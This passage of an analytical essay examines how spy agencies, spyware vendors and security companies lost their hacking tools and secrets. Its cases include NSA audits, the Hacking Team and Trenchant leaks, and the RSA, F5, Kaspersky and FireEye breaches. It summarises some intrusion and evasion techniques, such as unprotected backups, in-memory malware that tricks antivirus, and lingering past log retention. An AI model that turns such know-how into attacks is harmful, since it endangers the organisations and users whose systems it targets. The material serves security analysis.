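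Other countries have similar trouble. By 2023, journalists had obtained internal files from NTC Vulkan, a contractor to Russian military and intelligence agencies. In 2024, somebody posted files from the Chinese hacking contractor I-Soon online.

### The forty repairs

The NSA called its programme Secure-the-Net. The director wanted all 40 measures finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. Congress then asked the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General to check. The office's report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (August 2016), is dated two days after Martin's arrest.

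The auditors chose seven measures they considered higher-risk, all concerning privileged users and the movement of data. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its centre in Texas, its Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

| Measure | Had the NSA carried it out effectively? |
|---|---|
| Design a new system of administrator privileges | Yes |
| Count the administrators and remove privileges from those who didn't need them | Yes |
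| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly |
| Monitor what privileged users do | No |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | No |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | No |

The new privilege system divides administrators into tiers and gives each person only the powers the job requires, which is an improvement on letting every administrator do everything.

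The rule requiring two people in a machine room is meant to ensure that a thief needs an accomplice, or at least an inattentive colleague. But at three of the four sites, the auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked, and the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. Someone repairing one machine could therefore open the rack next to it while the other person looked away.

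The second proof of identity didn't yet cover all the riskiest administrators. Officials told the auditors they had followed no formal process in deciding whom to include first.

Three years after Snowden's theft, the NSA also had not fully introduced the technology to watch its privileged users, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. This was the measure most relevant to catching another Snowden. Censors have removed most of the details from the published version of the report.

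The NSA's attempt to reduce the number of privileged users went wrong at the start because the agency didn't know how many it had. Staff had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In July 2013 officials began taking privileges away from an arbitrary group of users, who had to email a justification to get them back. The agency recorded the reduction as complete that same month, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily.

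The NSA had similar trouble reducing the number of "data transfer agents", the people allowed to move data between systems on removable media. Its list of them had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's leak, so officials estimated how many there were. Early in 2014 the NSA made all of them reapply, received fewer applications than its estimate, and declared a reduction. Because the starting figure was an estimate, the NSA couldn't know whether the number had actually fallen. The number then grew over the following year. A senior official told the auditors that the NSA had really meant to vet the agents, which was worth doing, but the measure called for reducing their number.

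Two of the three failures were measures that the NSA's own records showed as complete. In some cases, officials announced that the work was finished before they wrote the internal report on what they had done. If a partial repair counts as half, the NSA had carried out the equivalent of three of the seven measures, or 43 per cent. The auditors picked those seven for their risk, so the result may not apply to the other 33. But a member of Congress who relied on the figure of 34 out of 40 would have thought the agency much safer than it was.

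The NSA's chief information officer, who replied for the agency, called its progress since 2013 "a good news story". He agreed with all the recommendations, but his plan for the second proof of identity still left out some administrators. He also objected to two passages:

- The auditors wrote that the NSA had been more concerned to take some action than to assess the risks and plan for them. He wanted them to speak of urgency instead. They accepted that the agency had been reacting to an emergency but kept their wording, because they thought it should still have drawn up a detailed strategy.
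- He thought the auditors implied that the NSA could get rid of insider risk altogether. They agreed that nobody could, but said the agency could have done more to reduce it.

He was right on the second point, but that is a weak defence for leaving a rack unlocked. The public could not see the exchange until 2017, when the government released a declassified version and FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported on it.

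### What later inspectors found

Pentagon auditors returned the next year. Most of the findings in the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) are redacted, but several recommendations are legible. The auditors told the NSA to identify every device on its network, find the desktop computers whose users nobody was monitoring, and count its enclaves, which are networks that sit behind a firewall separating them from the rest or that connect to nothing else.

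They also told the agency to immediately secure one enclave, whose name is blacked out. A footnote elsewhere in the report describes a network, its name also blacked out, as one of the NSA's "premier tools development, testing, and integration networks". If the two are the same, the NSA had left a network where it built tools poorly protected more than four years after Snowden's leaks and more than a year after the Shadow Brokers appeared.

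This time Rogers replied personally. He accepted that the NSA had lacked a clear strategy, failed to carry out its plans fully, had too few internal controls and hadn't set up adequate physical inspections. The auditors still listed eight of their ten recommendations as unresolved, mostly because they wanted more from the agency than it had proposed. The two sides disagreed in substance only about inspections at the doors. The auditors reported that the NSA was doing fewer random inspections, and the agency replied that they had left out another kind of exit check, which had increased. Contractors did those checks without metal detectors, so they might well have missed a thumb drive.

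In its reply, the NSA attributed its slow progress to divided control of its computers. Until August 2016 its chief information officer set security policy for all of them but directly managed only the office systems and the largest mission systems, while other directorates ran the rest. The NSA's director could order a repair, but the official responsible for it didn't control many of the machines. The CIA had the same arrangement when Schulte stole from it.

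The NSA told the auditors that the divided control of its computers was a key reason for the reorganisation known as NSA21, though most of the public argument was about whether to merge attackers with defenders. NSA21 put all the computers under one official, who then set up a far more thorough system of repairs. Each network had a checklist, an official verifier for each item, and a senior person responsible for getting it done. Twelve teams helped the owners of individual enclaves. From September 2017 the agency sent weekly notices about computers that lacked user activity monitoring. Nobody could start a new enclave without written approval.

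Experts from the NSA's spying and defensive missions had together ranked the risks for this second round of repairs. People who hold the carry-over view would recommend this, and it may well have produced a better list. The ranking was ready in August 2015, but a year later the chief information officer still couldn't enforce it on many of the systems.

The NSA expected to finish by mid-2018. That July, its inspector general published a report covering the previous October to March. *NSA Watchdog* (Ackerman, 2018) says inspectors found "many instances" of staff not following the rules. Security plans were inaccurate or incomplete, the agency hadn't properly implemented the two-person rule, and staff weren't scanning removable media for viruses. Ackerman also quotes a former employee who said most of the NSA's operators knew how to get anything they wanted off the secret networks and onto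 the internet, even without a USB drive.

That report covered a period before the deadline, so it doesn't prove that the new system had failed. The problems in the later reports are harder to excuse. The inspector general listed the same three problems for April to September 2021, according to ClearanceJobs (2022), and the NSA Office of the Inspector General was still listing them in September 2022. Inspectors were still finding machine rooms that didn't follow the two-person rule nine years after the NSA began work on it in 2013.

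The inspectors visited different sites at different times, and they repeated almost the same words from one report to the next without saying how many failures they had found. The problem could therefore have become much rarer without the wording changing. The missing virus scans would also have protected mainly against what people bring in, and would have done little to stop someone like Pho from carrying files out.

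There are also signs of improvement. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021), covering October 2020 to March 2021, credits the agency with "significant progress" on its backlog of recommendations. The backlog fell from 677 in March 2022 to 561 six months later. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) puts it at 258 in September 2025, 62 per cent below the March 2022 figure. This decline suggests that the agency doesn't simply ignore its inspectors, but the totals include recommendations on surveillance law, accounting and emergency planning, so they are weak evidence about any one security measure.

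### How long should it take?

The NSA has a good argument that repairs on this scale take years. Its staff have to bring in the kinds of technology that foreign targets use so they can learn to break into it, and they have to study hostile software without letting it escape. In 2017 they were still discovering enclaves they hadn't known about. While trying to lock down their own networks, they were also under pressure to share more with other intelligence agencies and were doing most of the technical work on a common computer system for all the agencies.

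Suppose, for illustration, that the NSA had 1,000 enclaves and that each of its 12 teams could bring one up to standard every week. The first round would take about 19 months, and by then some of the early enclaves would have changed. The mid-2018 deadline looks optimistic on those numbers, and Rogers's staff admitted that he had deliberately set a challenging goal.

The NSA's scale is a good explanation for delays in monitoring, which needs software that runs on thousands of unusual machines without breaking them, but a poor one for delays in locking server racks, deciding who holds the keys and keeping a list of privileged users. A medium-sized company could do those three things in a few weeks, and the NSA, though much larger, had three years before the first audit. If scale were the whole explanation, we would expect the easy repairs to be finished and the hard ones to be late. Instead,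 the agency had managed a fairly difficult redesign of administrator privileges but left racks unlocked.

Crowding out may explain some of this. The chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had to balance security against missions that changed every day, and a policy on keys could easily have been put off week after week for three years as a result. But ordinary bureaucracy would also explain it, since most of the organisations that ignored warnings from Joyce's testers weren't hacking anyone. No public figures show whether the NSA repairs known weaknesses more slowly than a bank or a ministry of similar size.

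The evidence for the authority view is better, though mixed. Progress seems to have picked up once a single official controlled all the computers, and outside auditors found that work the NSA had reported as complete was unfinished. Yet all three problems that the NSA's own inspector general had raised in 2018 were still on the list in 2022. The official also worked for the director, who was responsible for the spying. The inspectors were independent, but they could only make recommendations and could not, for example, shut a machine room until somebody had locked the racks.

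## Does commercial survival change the result? Spyware and exploit companies exposed

A spy agency that loses its hacking tools will still have a budget next year, but a company that sells such tools may lose its customers if the tools get out. If weak incentives explain why the CIA and the NSA guarded their tools poorly, these companies should do better, because their income depends on tools that lose value once other people have them.

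### Gamma's support server

FinFisher was a spyware suite that Gamma Group, a British and German company, sold to governments. In August 2014, someone using the name Phineas Fisher published 40 gigabytes of Gamma's data. Meister, in *Gamma FinFisher hacked*, reports that the files apparently came from the company's customer support server. They included price lists, release notes and the source code of a tool for infecting the devices of people who visit a prepared website. According to Global Voices' *Massive Leak Opens New Investigation of FinFisher Surveillance Tools in Pakistan* (2014), the leak also contained the company's correspondence with customers and all the software it sold.

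Gamma needed this kind of server because its customers were scattered around the world and expected help and updates. According to a sales document in the leak, customers could download exploits from a web portal. The CIA's developers could at least put their network in a vault, but a vendor has to deliver its products. Even so, Gamma didn't have to keep years of letters and its whole product range where one break-in would expose them all.

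FinFisher may have learned of the theft only when the thief announced it. The newest file was dated 2 August, the day a parody Twitter account announced the hack, according to ProPublica's *Leaked Docs Show Spyware Used to Snoop on U.S. Computers*. When Meister called, the person who answered first denied that the company was FinFisher, then admitted it and refused to comment.

### Hacking Team's backups

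Hacking Team, an Italian company with a similar product, had more than nine months to learn from its competitor's breach before Phineas Fisher broke in there too. Cyber Law Toolkit's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)* dates the attack to 22 May 2015 and its discovery to 5 July, 44 days later. Investigators never established whether Fisher was one person or a group.

Fisher later published a guide to the break-in. Hacking Team had connected very few systems to the internet, according to ITPro's *Anatomy of a hack*, so Fisher spent two weeks reverse-engineering the software of a network appliance and found an unknown flaw. CIO reports that Fisher tested the exploit on other companies first, to make sure it wouldn't cause a crash that somebody might notice. Fisher then used it once against Hacking Team and installed a back door for later visits.

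The inside of the network was much easier to attack. Fisher found databases that required no password and held audio recordings from tests of the company's spyware. The backups were the more serious weakness. According to SecurityWeek, Hacking Team's documentation said that its storage devices belonged on a separate network, but a scan found some on the ordinary one. Fisher called these backups "the vulnerability that opened their doors". The leak that followed included source code, exploits and private messages.

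Most of these details come from a hacker who wanted to embarrass Hacking Team, though the published files confirm how far the hacker got. The details suggest that the company's staff applied what they knew as attackers, but only to the outer edge of the network. They had made it quite hard to break in, which is the second of six stages in Rob Joyce's account of an intrusion, but had done little to stop an intruder from moving through the network and collecting data. The company also had a sensible rule about backups that nobody enforced, much as the NSA had a two-person rule but left server racks unlocked.

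### The manager who oversaw the search for himself

Trenchant had more protection than either company. It belongs to L3Harris, a large American defence contractor, and it kept its exploits on a closed network. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, Peter Williams had "super user" access to that network, so he could see all its data, activity and logs. He had previously worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, apparently on a defensive team that looked for flaws in products meant to protect government networks.

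From April 2022 he copied exploit components at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. At home he removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, then used the name John Taylor to send the code to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The broker paid about $240,000 for the first item and agreed to pay $2 million for another. Some contracts also included payment for continuing support, in one case $10,000 a month. The Department of Justice says the contracts were worth up to $4 million in total and that he received $1.3 million.

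In October 2024, after the thefts had been going on for two and a half years, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams had just become general manager, and the company had him oversee the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had gone online from a machine that was supposed to stay offline. Trenchant later dismissed one of Williams's subordinates on suspicion of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. The man said he worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits.

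Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract. Days after delivering the code, he met FBI agents, who asked how a thief might have got it out. He said that someone with access to the network could have copied it to an external device without setting off any alarms. In August the agents showed him his contracts and payment records, and he admitted that he had taken the code that way.

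A judge sentenced Williams in February 2026 to 87 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* puts the company's loss at more than $35 million. That figure is uncertain. According to Zero Day, Williams had told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. The court eventually ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million in addition to an earlier $1.3 million. The companies' own evidence of their losses is sealed.

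Trenchant still had a financial reason to take precautions. If a $35 million theft had a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, a company that cared only about money should have been willing to spend up to $1.75 million a year to prevent it. That would pay several people to read logs full time. But a thief's incentives can differ from the employer's. Williams accepted $1.3 million for tools that may have been worth many times more to Trenchant, and he already earned over $775,000 a year. His lawyer blamed depression and exhaustion, while prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury. A company can't rule out either by making secrecy profitable.

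The case supports the authority view more strongly than any other in the commercial record. An inquiry that reported to the thief cleared the network within weeks, and it was the FBI, an outside body, that found him. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Trenchant, since the FBI can obtain search warrants and a company can't. But L3Harris could have assigned the inquiry to someone outside the unit, and someone other than the general manager could have reviewed what super users copied.

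### NSO, Intellexa and the stray iPhone kits

In 2018 Israeli prosecutors accused a programmer at NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, of trying to sell the company's product for $50 million in cryptocurrency. They said he looked up how to disable NSO's block on external drives, a control that the CIA's network lacked. They also said he copied the software after managers had called him to a hearing about his dismissal. The prospective buyer warned NSO. If the prosecutors were right, the company would have done better to cut off his access before the hearing.

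In December 2025 journalists published internal documents and training videos from Intellexa, which sells the phone spyware Predator. Amnesty International analysed the material and concluded that Intellexa staff could connect remotely to customers' systems and see information about surveillance targets. How the material got out is not publicly known. If Amnesty is right, governments that bought Predator were also trusting Intellexa staff they had never vetted.

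Two collections of iPhone exploits that Google described in 2026 may have come from similar losses. One was Coruna, the kit that ended up with criminals. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Williams could have been the source, but so could a careless customer. Google Threat Intelligence Group found several groups using the other collection, DarkSword, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One of them was a suspected Russian espionage group that had also used Coruna. Use by several groups doesn't prove that an exploit's maker lost it, because the maker may have sold it to several buyers.

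### What exposure cost the companies

Phineas Fisher wanted Hacking Team to "go out of business", according to a tweet quoted in Engadget's *How spyware peddler Hacking Team was publicly dismantled* (2015). By then, the FinFisher spyware business had survived such a leak. BloombergQuint's *Spyware Vendor FinFisher Claims Insolvency Amid Investigation* reports that Gamma's FinFisher unit dissolved in 2014, but German companies continued to sell the spyware.

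The year after the leak, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, searched for the spyware's users by exploiting a mistake in FinFisher's design. *Pay No Attention to the Server Behind the Proxy* (2015) explains the method. Each government customer had a master server on its own premises and could hide it behind relays, usually rented computers in other countries. According to FinFisher's documentation, relays made it "practically impossible" to find the headquarters. To avoid suspicion, a relay showed visitors an ordinary web page, such as Google's, but it fetched that page through the master server. When the researchers sent a relay the search "my ip address", Google's reply therefore contained the master's address. Relays that showed Yahoo's home page revealed the customer's city, because Yahoo tailors the page to local news and weather. The researchers traced one of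 these relays, in Lithuania, to Caracas.

The scans found 135 servers and 33 likely government users in 32 countries, including 16 countries where neither earlier research nor leaked documents had shown any sign of FinFisher. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab told CBS News that the company seemed to have "a healthy client base" despite the hack. Softpedia's *FinFisher Spyware Becomes More Popular Among Government Agencies* goes too far in suggesting that the leak was good publicity. The researchers had a new method that could tell masters from relays, so some of the 16 countries may have been customers all along. Others may have been part-way through contracts they had already paid for. But the scans are hard to reconcile with a mass departure of customers.

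German prosecutors put FinFisher out of business. ECCHR, a human rights law group in Berlin, says that the authorities began investigating in July 2019 whether the company had sold spyware to Turkey without an export licence. They searched its offices in October 2020 and seized its accounts, and it filed for insolvency in early 2022, more than seven years after the leak. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four managers over the exports, but not over the loss of customers' secrets.

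Hacking Team suffered more. After the leak, it asked its customers, including police forces, to stop using its spyware. Kovacs reported later in 2015 that the company still seemed confident the leak would not damage its business. In April 2019 another Italian firm, InTheCyber, bought it and created Memento Labs, according to Wikipedia's *HackingTeam*. Press accounts put the price at one euro. If they are right, the owners had lost nearly everything, though other troubles in the four years after the leak may have contributed. The business continued, and Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, notes reports linking Memento's spyware to attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus.

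NSO was still selling spyware in 2022, four years after its programmer's arrest. Uren expects governments to respond to the Trenchant case by demanding better staff vetting, rather than abandoning such companies. Many police forces and smaller agencies need exploits but can't build their own, and the NSA doesn't want to share its best ones with agencies that might use them carelessly. These buyers have few alternatives, so they will tolerate serious security failures by their suppliers.

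Exposed vendors therefore seem to suffer commercially only unevenly and late. Customers have difficulty rewarding good security before a breach, because they can test whether spyware infects a phone but can't easily see how the vendor stores its backups. A vendor that spends more on internal security has to raise its prices or accept a lower profit, and sees little benefit until a competitor is hacked.

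A leak at one spyware company can also expose a rival's customers. Citizen Lab identified an Egyptian agency as a user of Gamma's FinFisher partly because one of Hacking Team's leaked emails came from the same internet address as a FinFisher server. A Hacking Team employee had been installing his company's product at the agency.

### Small, hated and heavily targeted

These companies may have failed for reasons largely unrelated to offensive work. They sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, which made them enemies. iTnews' *How a lone hacker cracked Hacking Team* reports that Fisher gave a political motive for the attack. A company that sells accounting software is unlikely to attract someone willing to spend two weeks finding a new flaw in its equipment.

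The same persona claimed the hacks of both Gamma and Hacking Team, so the two cases are also weaker evidence than unconnected ones would be. They may reflect one attacker's determination as much as the state of security across the industry.

Hatred explains why Fisher attacked, but not why Fisher found a database without a password. Setting one takes little effort, and a company that knows it is hated has more reason to do it. Hatred also doesn't explain the two insider cases, because Williams wanted money and, according to prosecutors, so did the programmer at NSO.

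Small size is a plausible reason for some of the neglect, since a small company may have nobody who works only on internal security. But Trenchant had the resources of L3Harris. It grew out of two specialist Australian firms, Linchpin Labs and Azimuth Security, founded in 2007 and 2008. Neither had a publicly known theft before L3Harris bought them in 2018. The known theft came after they had joined a large company that Uren assumes already had fairly strict security procedures. One case isn't enough to conclude that growth did any harm, but it is some evidence against small size as the explanation.

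### Vendors with no known loss

Other skilled vendors have had no publicly known theft of their data, including VUPEN, the French company that supplied exploits to Gamma. That arrangement is public only because Fisher published a document in which Gamma's sales staff had described it. Even if VUPEN protected its own files very well, it couldn't protect the information its customers held about it.

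The absence of a publicly known breach is weak evidence that a vendor is secure. In September 2025, Trenchant would have counted as an elite vendor with no known loss, although Williams had been stealing from it for more than three years. The breaches of Gamma and Hacking Team became famous because their attacker wanted publicity. Operation Zero wanted working exploits, which are worth more if the owner doesn't know they have been stolen.

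Suppose half of all vendors suffer a serious theft in a decade and the public hears about a quarter of those thefts. Of every 1,000 vendors, 125 would be publicly known victims, 375 would have lost secrets without the public hearing of it, and 500 would have lost nothing. Among the 875 with a clean public record, 43 per cent would have suffered a theft, not much lower than the 50 per cent for all vendors.

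## Do defensive specialists fare better? Breaches of security companies

Companies that sell protection are a useful test of the crowding-out view because they have no offensive mission competing with their own security. If they lose secrets in much the same way as spy agencies and spyware vendors, an offensive culture can't be the whole explanation. The contrast isn't perfect, because some of these companies run red teams for customers.

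### Ordinary mistakes at RSA and F5

The American company RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices displaying a number that changes about once a minute. Employees type the number along with a password as a second proof of identity.

Early in 2011 hackers emailed four RSA employees. According to eWeek, the message landed in the junk folder, but one of the four opened it anyway, along with an attached spreadsheet. The spreadsheet, named "2011 Recruitment Plan" according to KrebsOnSecurity (2011), used a zero-day in Adobe Flash to give the hackers control of the computer. Wanner (2011), in *RSA/EMC*, summarises an RSA manager's account that the recipients were not prominent and that the hackers had probably picked them from social networking sites.

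On 17 March RSA told customers in an open letter that its security systems had identified the attack in progress. By then the hackers had taken information about SecurID. RSA was confident that this didn't allow "a successful direct attack" on customers, but thought it could weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack. RSA didn't explain in the letter what the information was. A token's numbers depend on a secret value stored inside it, and a thief with a list of those values could in principle work out what each token would display.

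Critics thought RSA was too vague about the breach. *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), a post on a Columbia University blog, argues that customers couldn't judge their risk without more detail. In *Breach of Trust*, Carr (2011) compared RSA's successive statements and found that they didn't adequately explain what the hackers took, how much they took, or whom it affected.

In June RSA confirmed that somebody had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. It then offered some customers replacement tokens, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). The Finnish security company F-Secure describes a theory that a state had wanted military secrets from Lockheed and Northrop Grumman all along, and broke into RSA because its tokens were blocking access. In that account the hackers then got into the contractors'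 networks. But RSA's chairman, Coviello, told the House intelligence committee in *Written Testimony* (2011) that the company knew of only one later attack that used its information, and that the target had reported that the attack had failed.

F5 sells BIG-IP, a system that directs internet traffic to the right servers and screens it for attacks. People briefed by F5 told Claims Journal (2025) that hackers broke in late in 2023 through the company's own BIG-IP software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. They also said that staff had not followed the security guidelines F5 gives its customers. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year. Many companies delete logs after about a year because they are expensive to store, so an intruder who waits that long can still have access after the record of the break-in is gone. People familiar with the matter blamed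 Chinese state hackers, and a Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, says the company "learned" of the intrusion on 9 August 2025, but doesn't say whether its own staff noticed or somebody told them. The hackers had taken part of the BIG-IP source code, information about flaws that F5 was still fixing, and details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems. F5 announced this on 15 October, after the Justice Department approved a delay.

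F5 released updates that fixed the serious flaws the hackers had read about. A week later, in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), its security chief reported 24,000 downloads and admitted that "our controls were uneven". F5 had since improved how it tracked its own equipment and updates, a task the NSA had also struggled with. It gave customers a guide to searching for the intruders and, on request, signs of the intrusion.

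F5 is the clearest evidence here that offensive work doesn't explain every security failure. Its staff knew the danger of an exposed BIG-IP device well enough to warn customers about it, much as the CIA's developers knew what a thumb drive could do. F5 Neglected that danger on its own systems even though it had no foreign targets to divert its attention.

### Harder intrusions at Kaspersky and FireEye

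The hackers who broke into Kaspersky first targeted an employee in one of its smaller Asia-Pacific offices, probably by email. They erased one early victim's mailbox and browsing history to hide how they had got in. Kaspersky Lab's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015) infers that they used a zero-day, because the first computers they infected were fully up to date. They then gained administrator privileges and sent their malware to other machines as installation packages, which is how administrators normally distribute software.

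The malware, which Kaspersky named Duqu 2.0, ran in a computer's memory and left almost nothing on its disk. When it found Kaspersky's antivirus program, it altered part of the program in memory so that the antivirus treated the malware as trusted. It could also protect itself with a feature meant to stop attackers from shutting down the antivirus.

Kaspersky discovered the intrusion in early spring 2015, while testing a prototype product on its own network. The hackers had apparently used a Windows flaw before Microsoft fixed it in November 2014, which suggests they had been inside for at least three or four months. According to Kaspersky Lab's *Duqu is back* (2015), they wanted details of its newest technology and current investigations, and showed no interest in its sales or legal departments. Eugene Kaspersky, the chief executive, told Dark Reading he was "pretty sure" the intruders had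 watched how his company finds malware (*Duqu 2.0 Attack On Kaspersky Lab Opens Chilling New Chapter In Cyber*). Watching this could show a state's hackers which of their own tools Kaspersky was about to expose.

The company blamed a state but did not name it. It published a long technical report and indicators that others could use to recognise the malware. It also reported a zero-day vulnerability to Microsoft, which fixed it the day before the announcement.

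In October 2017 American newspapers reported that the intruders were Israeli spies, and that while inside Kaspersky's network they had seen Russian government hackers using its antivirus software to search customers' computers for American secrets. Antivirus software is well suited to this, because it reads the files on a computer and can send suspicious ones back to the company. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. It said its software had collected NSA tools from a home computer, apparently Nghia Pho's, because it had correctly recognised them as malware, and that the company had deleted the files. The Israeli evidence isn't public. If the reports are true, Kaspersky either cooperated with the Russian services or failed to notice them, and only the second would be a failure of self-protection.

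FireEye, an American company that investigates breaches for its clients, announced on 8 December 2020 that hackers had stolen tools from its red team. Fortune (2020) reported that investigators believed the hackers were closely aligned with the Russian government. FireEye's chief executive said the hackers had mainly looked for information about certain government customers, in a statement quoted by Cluley in *FireEye hacked. “State-sponsored attackers” blamed as Red Team tools stolen*.

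Five days later FireEye revealed that the hackers had used a tampered update to Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds. Customers had been installing such updates since the spring. FireEye detected the hackers after somebody registered a second phone to approve logins to an employee's account. Security staff asked the employee about the phone and learned that it belonged to somebody else.

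The SolarWinds campaign allows an unusually good comparison because the same hackers used the same way into many organisations at about the same time. Up to 18,000 customers installed a tampered update, and the hackers went on to exploit about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. A few victims noticed something odd earlier in the year, but FireEye was the first to trace the intrusion to the update and tell the public. Its expertise helped it find the hackers but didn't keep them out. Kaspersky likewise exposed malware that had infected both it and other victims, some of them connected with the international talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

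### How countermeasures work

When it announced the theft, FireEye published what it called countermeasures, which help other people notice or block the stolen tools. It released more than 300, according to the chief executive's statement in HSToday, and FireEye (2020) lists four formats:

- **YARA** rules describe patterns of text or bytes inside a file, and a scanner reports any file that matches.
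- **ClamAV** signatures do a similar job in a free antivirus program.
- **Snort** rules look for patterns in network traffic, such as the way a tool contacts the person controlling it.
- **OpenIOC** is a standard format for listing the traces an intrusion leaves, such as file names and altered settings.

If a stolen tool contained a misspelt error message and contacted its controller with a request that always began with the same odd phrase, a YARA rule could search for the misspelling and a Snort rule for the phrase. A hospital could then search all its computers for the tool without having a copy, so FireEye wouldn't have to publish the tool and thereby help criminals.

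FireEye also listed the known flaws that its tools exploited, so organisations could fix those first. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FireEye Security Incident* told organisations to look for vulnerable software, especially on devices exposed to the internet, and to require a second proof of identity for remote access. These measures would help even against a thief who rewrote the tools.

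The main weakness of detection rules is that a thief can rewrite the stolen tools to evade them. In the example, a thief who corrected the spelling and changed the phrase would defeat both. Good rules therefore match something hard to change, such as the way a tool encrypts its messages. Rules also help only the organisations that install them, and the tools' owner has to know which ones were stolen before it can write the rules. FireEye had seen nobody use its tools when it announced the theft, but the countermeasures can't be the reason. Many of the tools were already public and none contained a zero-day, so skilled hackers may have had little use for them.

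For the same reason, FireEye gave up little by publishing detection rules for its stolen tools. An offensive unit that did the same would help its targets find its implants, and would confirm that the tools were its own. That doesn't excuse the CIA for having no such rules ready. A unit can write them while it builds a tool, keep them secret until a theft, and then share them privately with allied governments and antivirus companies if it doesn't want to publish them.

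### Prevention, detection and response

Detection lag is the time between a theft and the owner's discovery of it. None of the four companies gave a date for the theft, so the lag in the table is measured from the break-in.

| | RSA | Kaspersky | FireEye | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2011 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Suspected attacker | A state | Israel | Russia | China |
| Way in | Email with a zero-day | Probably email with a zero-day | Tampered SolarWinds update | F5's own exposed software |
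| Taken | SecurID information | Research and product information | Red-team tools | Source code, details of unfixed flaws |
| Detection lag | Unclear; found in progress | Probably 3–4 months or more | Probably months | About 20 months |
| Who noticed | RSA | Kaspersky | FireEye | Not disclosed |
| Response | Advice, later new tokens | Technical report, signs of intrusion | Over 300 countermeasures | Fixes; signs of intrusion on request |

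These cases can't show whether specialists prevent more break-ins, because nobody knows how many attempts they stopped. But they show that specialists can fail at basic precautions, and breaches in 2026 suggest the same. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that somebody used a former employee's account to copy about 170 private code repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company. Chainalysis, which traces stolen cryptocurrency and is only loosely a security company, had to shut down services after an attack by AI agents. The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) reports that the attack exposed login details for all its users.

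The password manager 1Password lost source code and customer records in November 2026. *1Password Breach Exposes Customer Data, Internal Source Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the hacker used an employee's account on the code-hosting site GitHub and also pushed malicious code. *1Password says hacker breached employee GitHub account and stole limited customer data* (Jones, 2026) reports the company's statement that the vaults holding customers' passwords were safe. 1Password encrypts the vaults with keys that it doesn't hold, so a thief who copied the vaults couldn't read them. An offensive unit can't copy this design completely, because its developers have to read their own code, but it could encrypt old projects and give the keys to somebody outside the team.

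The evidence that specialists are better at noticing break-ins is stronger. At least three of the four companies discovered their own, whereas WikiLeaks told the CIA about its theft and the FBI told Trenchant. Coviello cited a Verizon study from 2011 in which 86 per cent of victims heard about a breach from somebody else. If each of the four companies had only a 14 per cent chance of noticing for itself, the chance that at least three would do so is:

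4 × 0.14³ × 0.86 + 0.14⁴ = about 1 per cent

That probably exaggerates the specialists' advantage. A company that catches its own intruder has more reason to publish the details, because they reflect well on it, so such cases are more likely to become well known. The specialists also weren't clearly faster, since F5 took about twice as long as the CIA's 321 days.

The comparison with spy agencies is also uneven because all four companies lost secrets to outsiders, while the known culprits at the CIA, the NSA and Trenchant were mostly insiders. An outsider has to do something unusual, such as registering an unfamiliar phone, while insiders like Joshua Schulte and Peter Williams could log in normally. FireEye's success therefore doesn't show that its staff would have caught a colleague copying secrets to a portable drive.

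Specialists have an advantage in responding to a theft, though RSA used it poorly. The advantage probably comes more from their mission than from their skill. F5 could make its stolen list of flaws less useful by issuing fixes, which its customers wanted anyway, but an offensive unit that gets its stolen zero-days fixed can no longer use them itself. Investors also react faster than a spyware vendor's customers seem to. FireEye's shares fell by almost 10 per cent in after-hours trading on the day it announced its breach, and F5's fell by more than 10 per cent the day after its announcement. The crowding-out view therefore explains differences in what happens after a theft better than why thefts happen, since companies with no offensive mission suffered them too.

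### What a fair comparison would require

State hackers target security companies because one break-in may lead to many others. Senator Bill Cassidy wrote in a letter to F5 that 85 per cent of the Fortune 500 use the company's products. A hacker who finds a new flaw in the stolen BIG-IP code could use it against any of them. Security companies may therefore face more attacks, and more skilled ones, than an ordinary firm.

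Law also affects which breaches the public hears about. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have generally had to disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The rule doesn't cover spy agencies or privately held spyware vendors, so a raw count of public breaches would make the security companies look worse even if every group lost secrets equally often.

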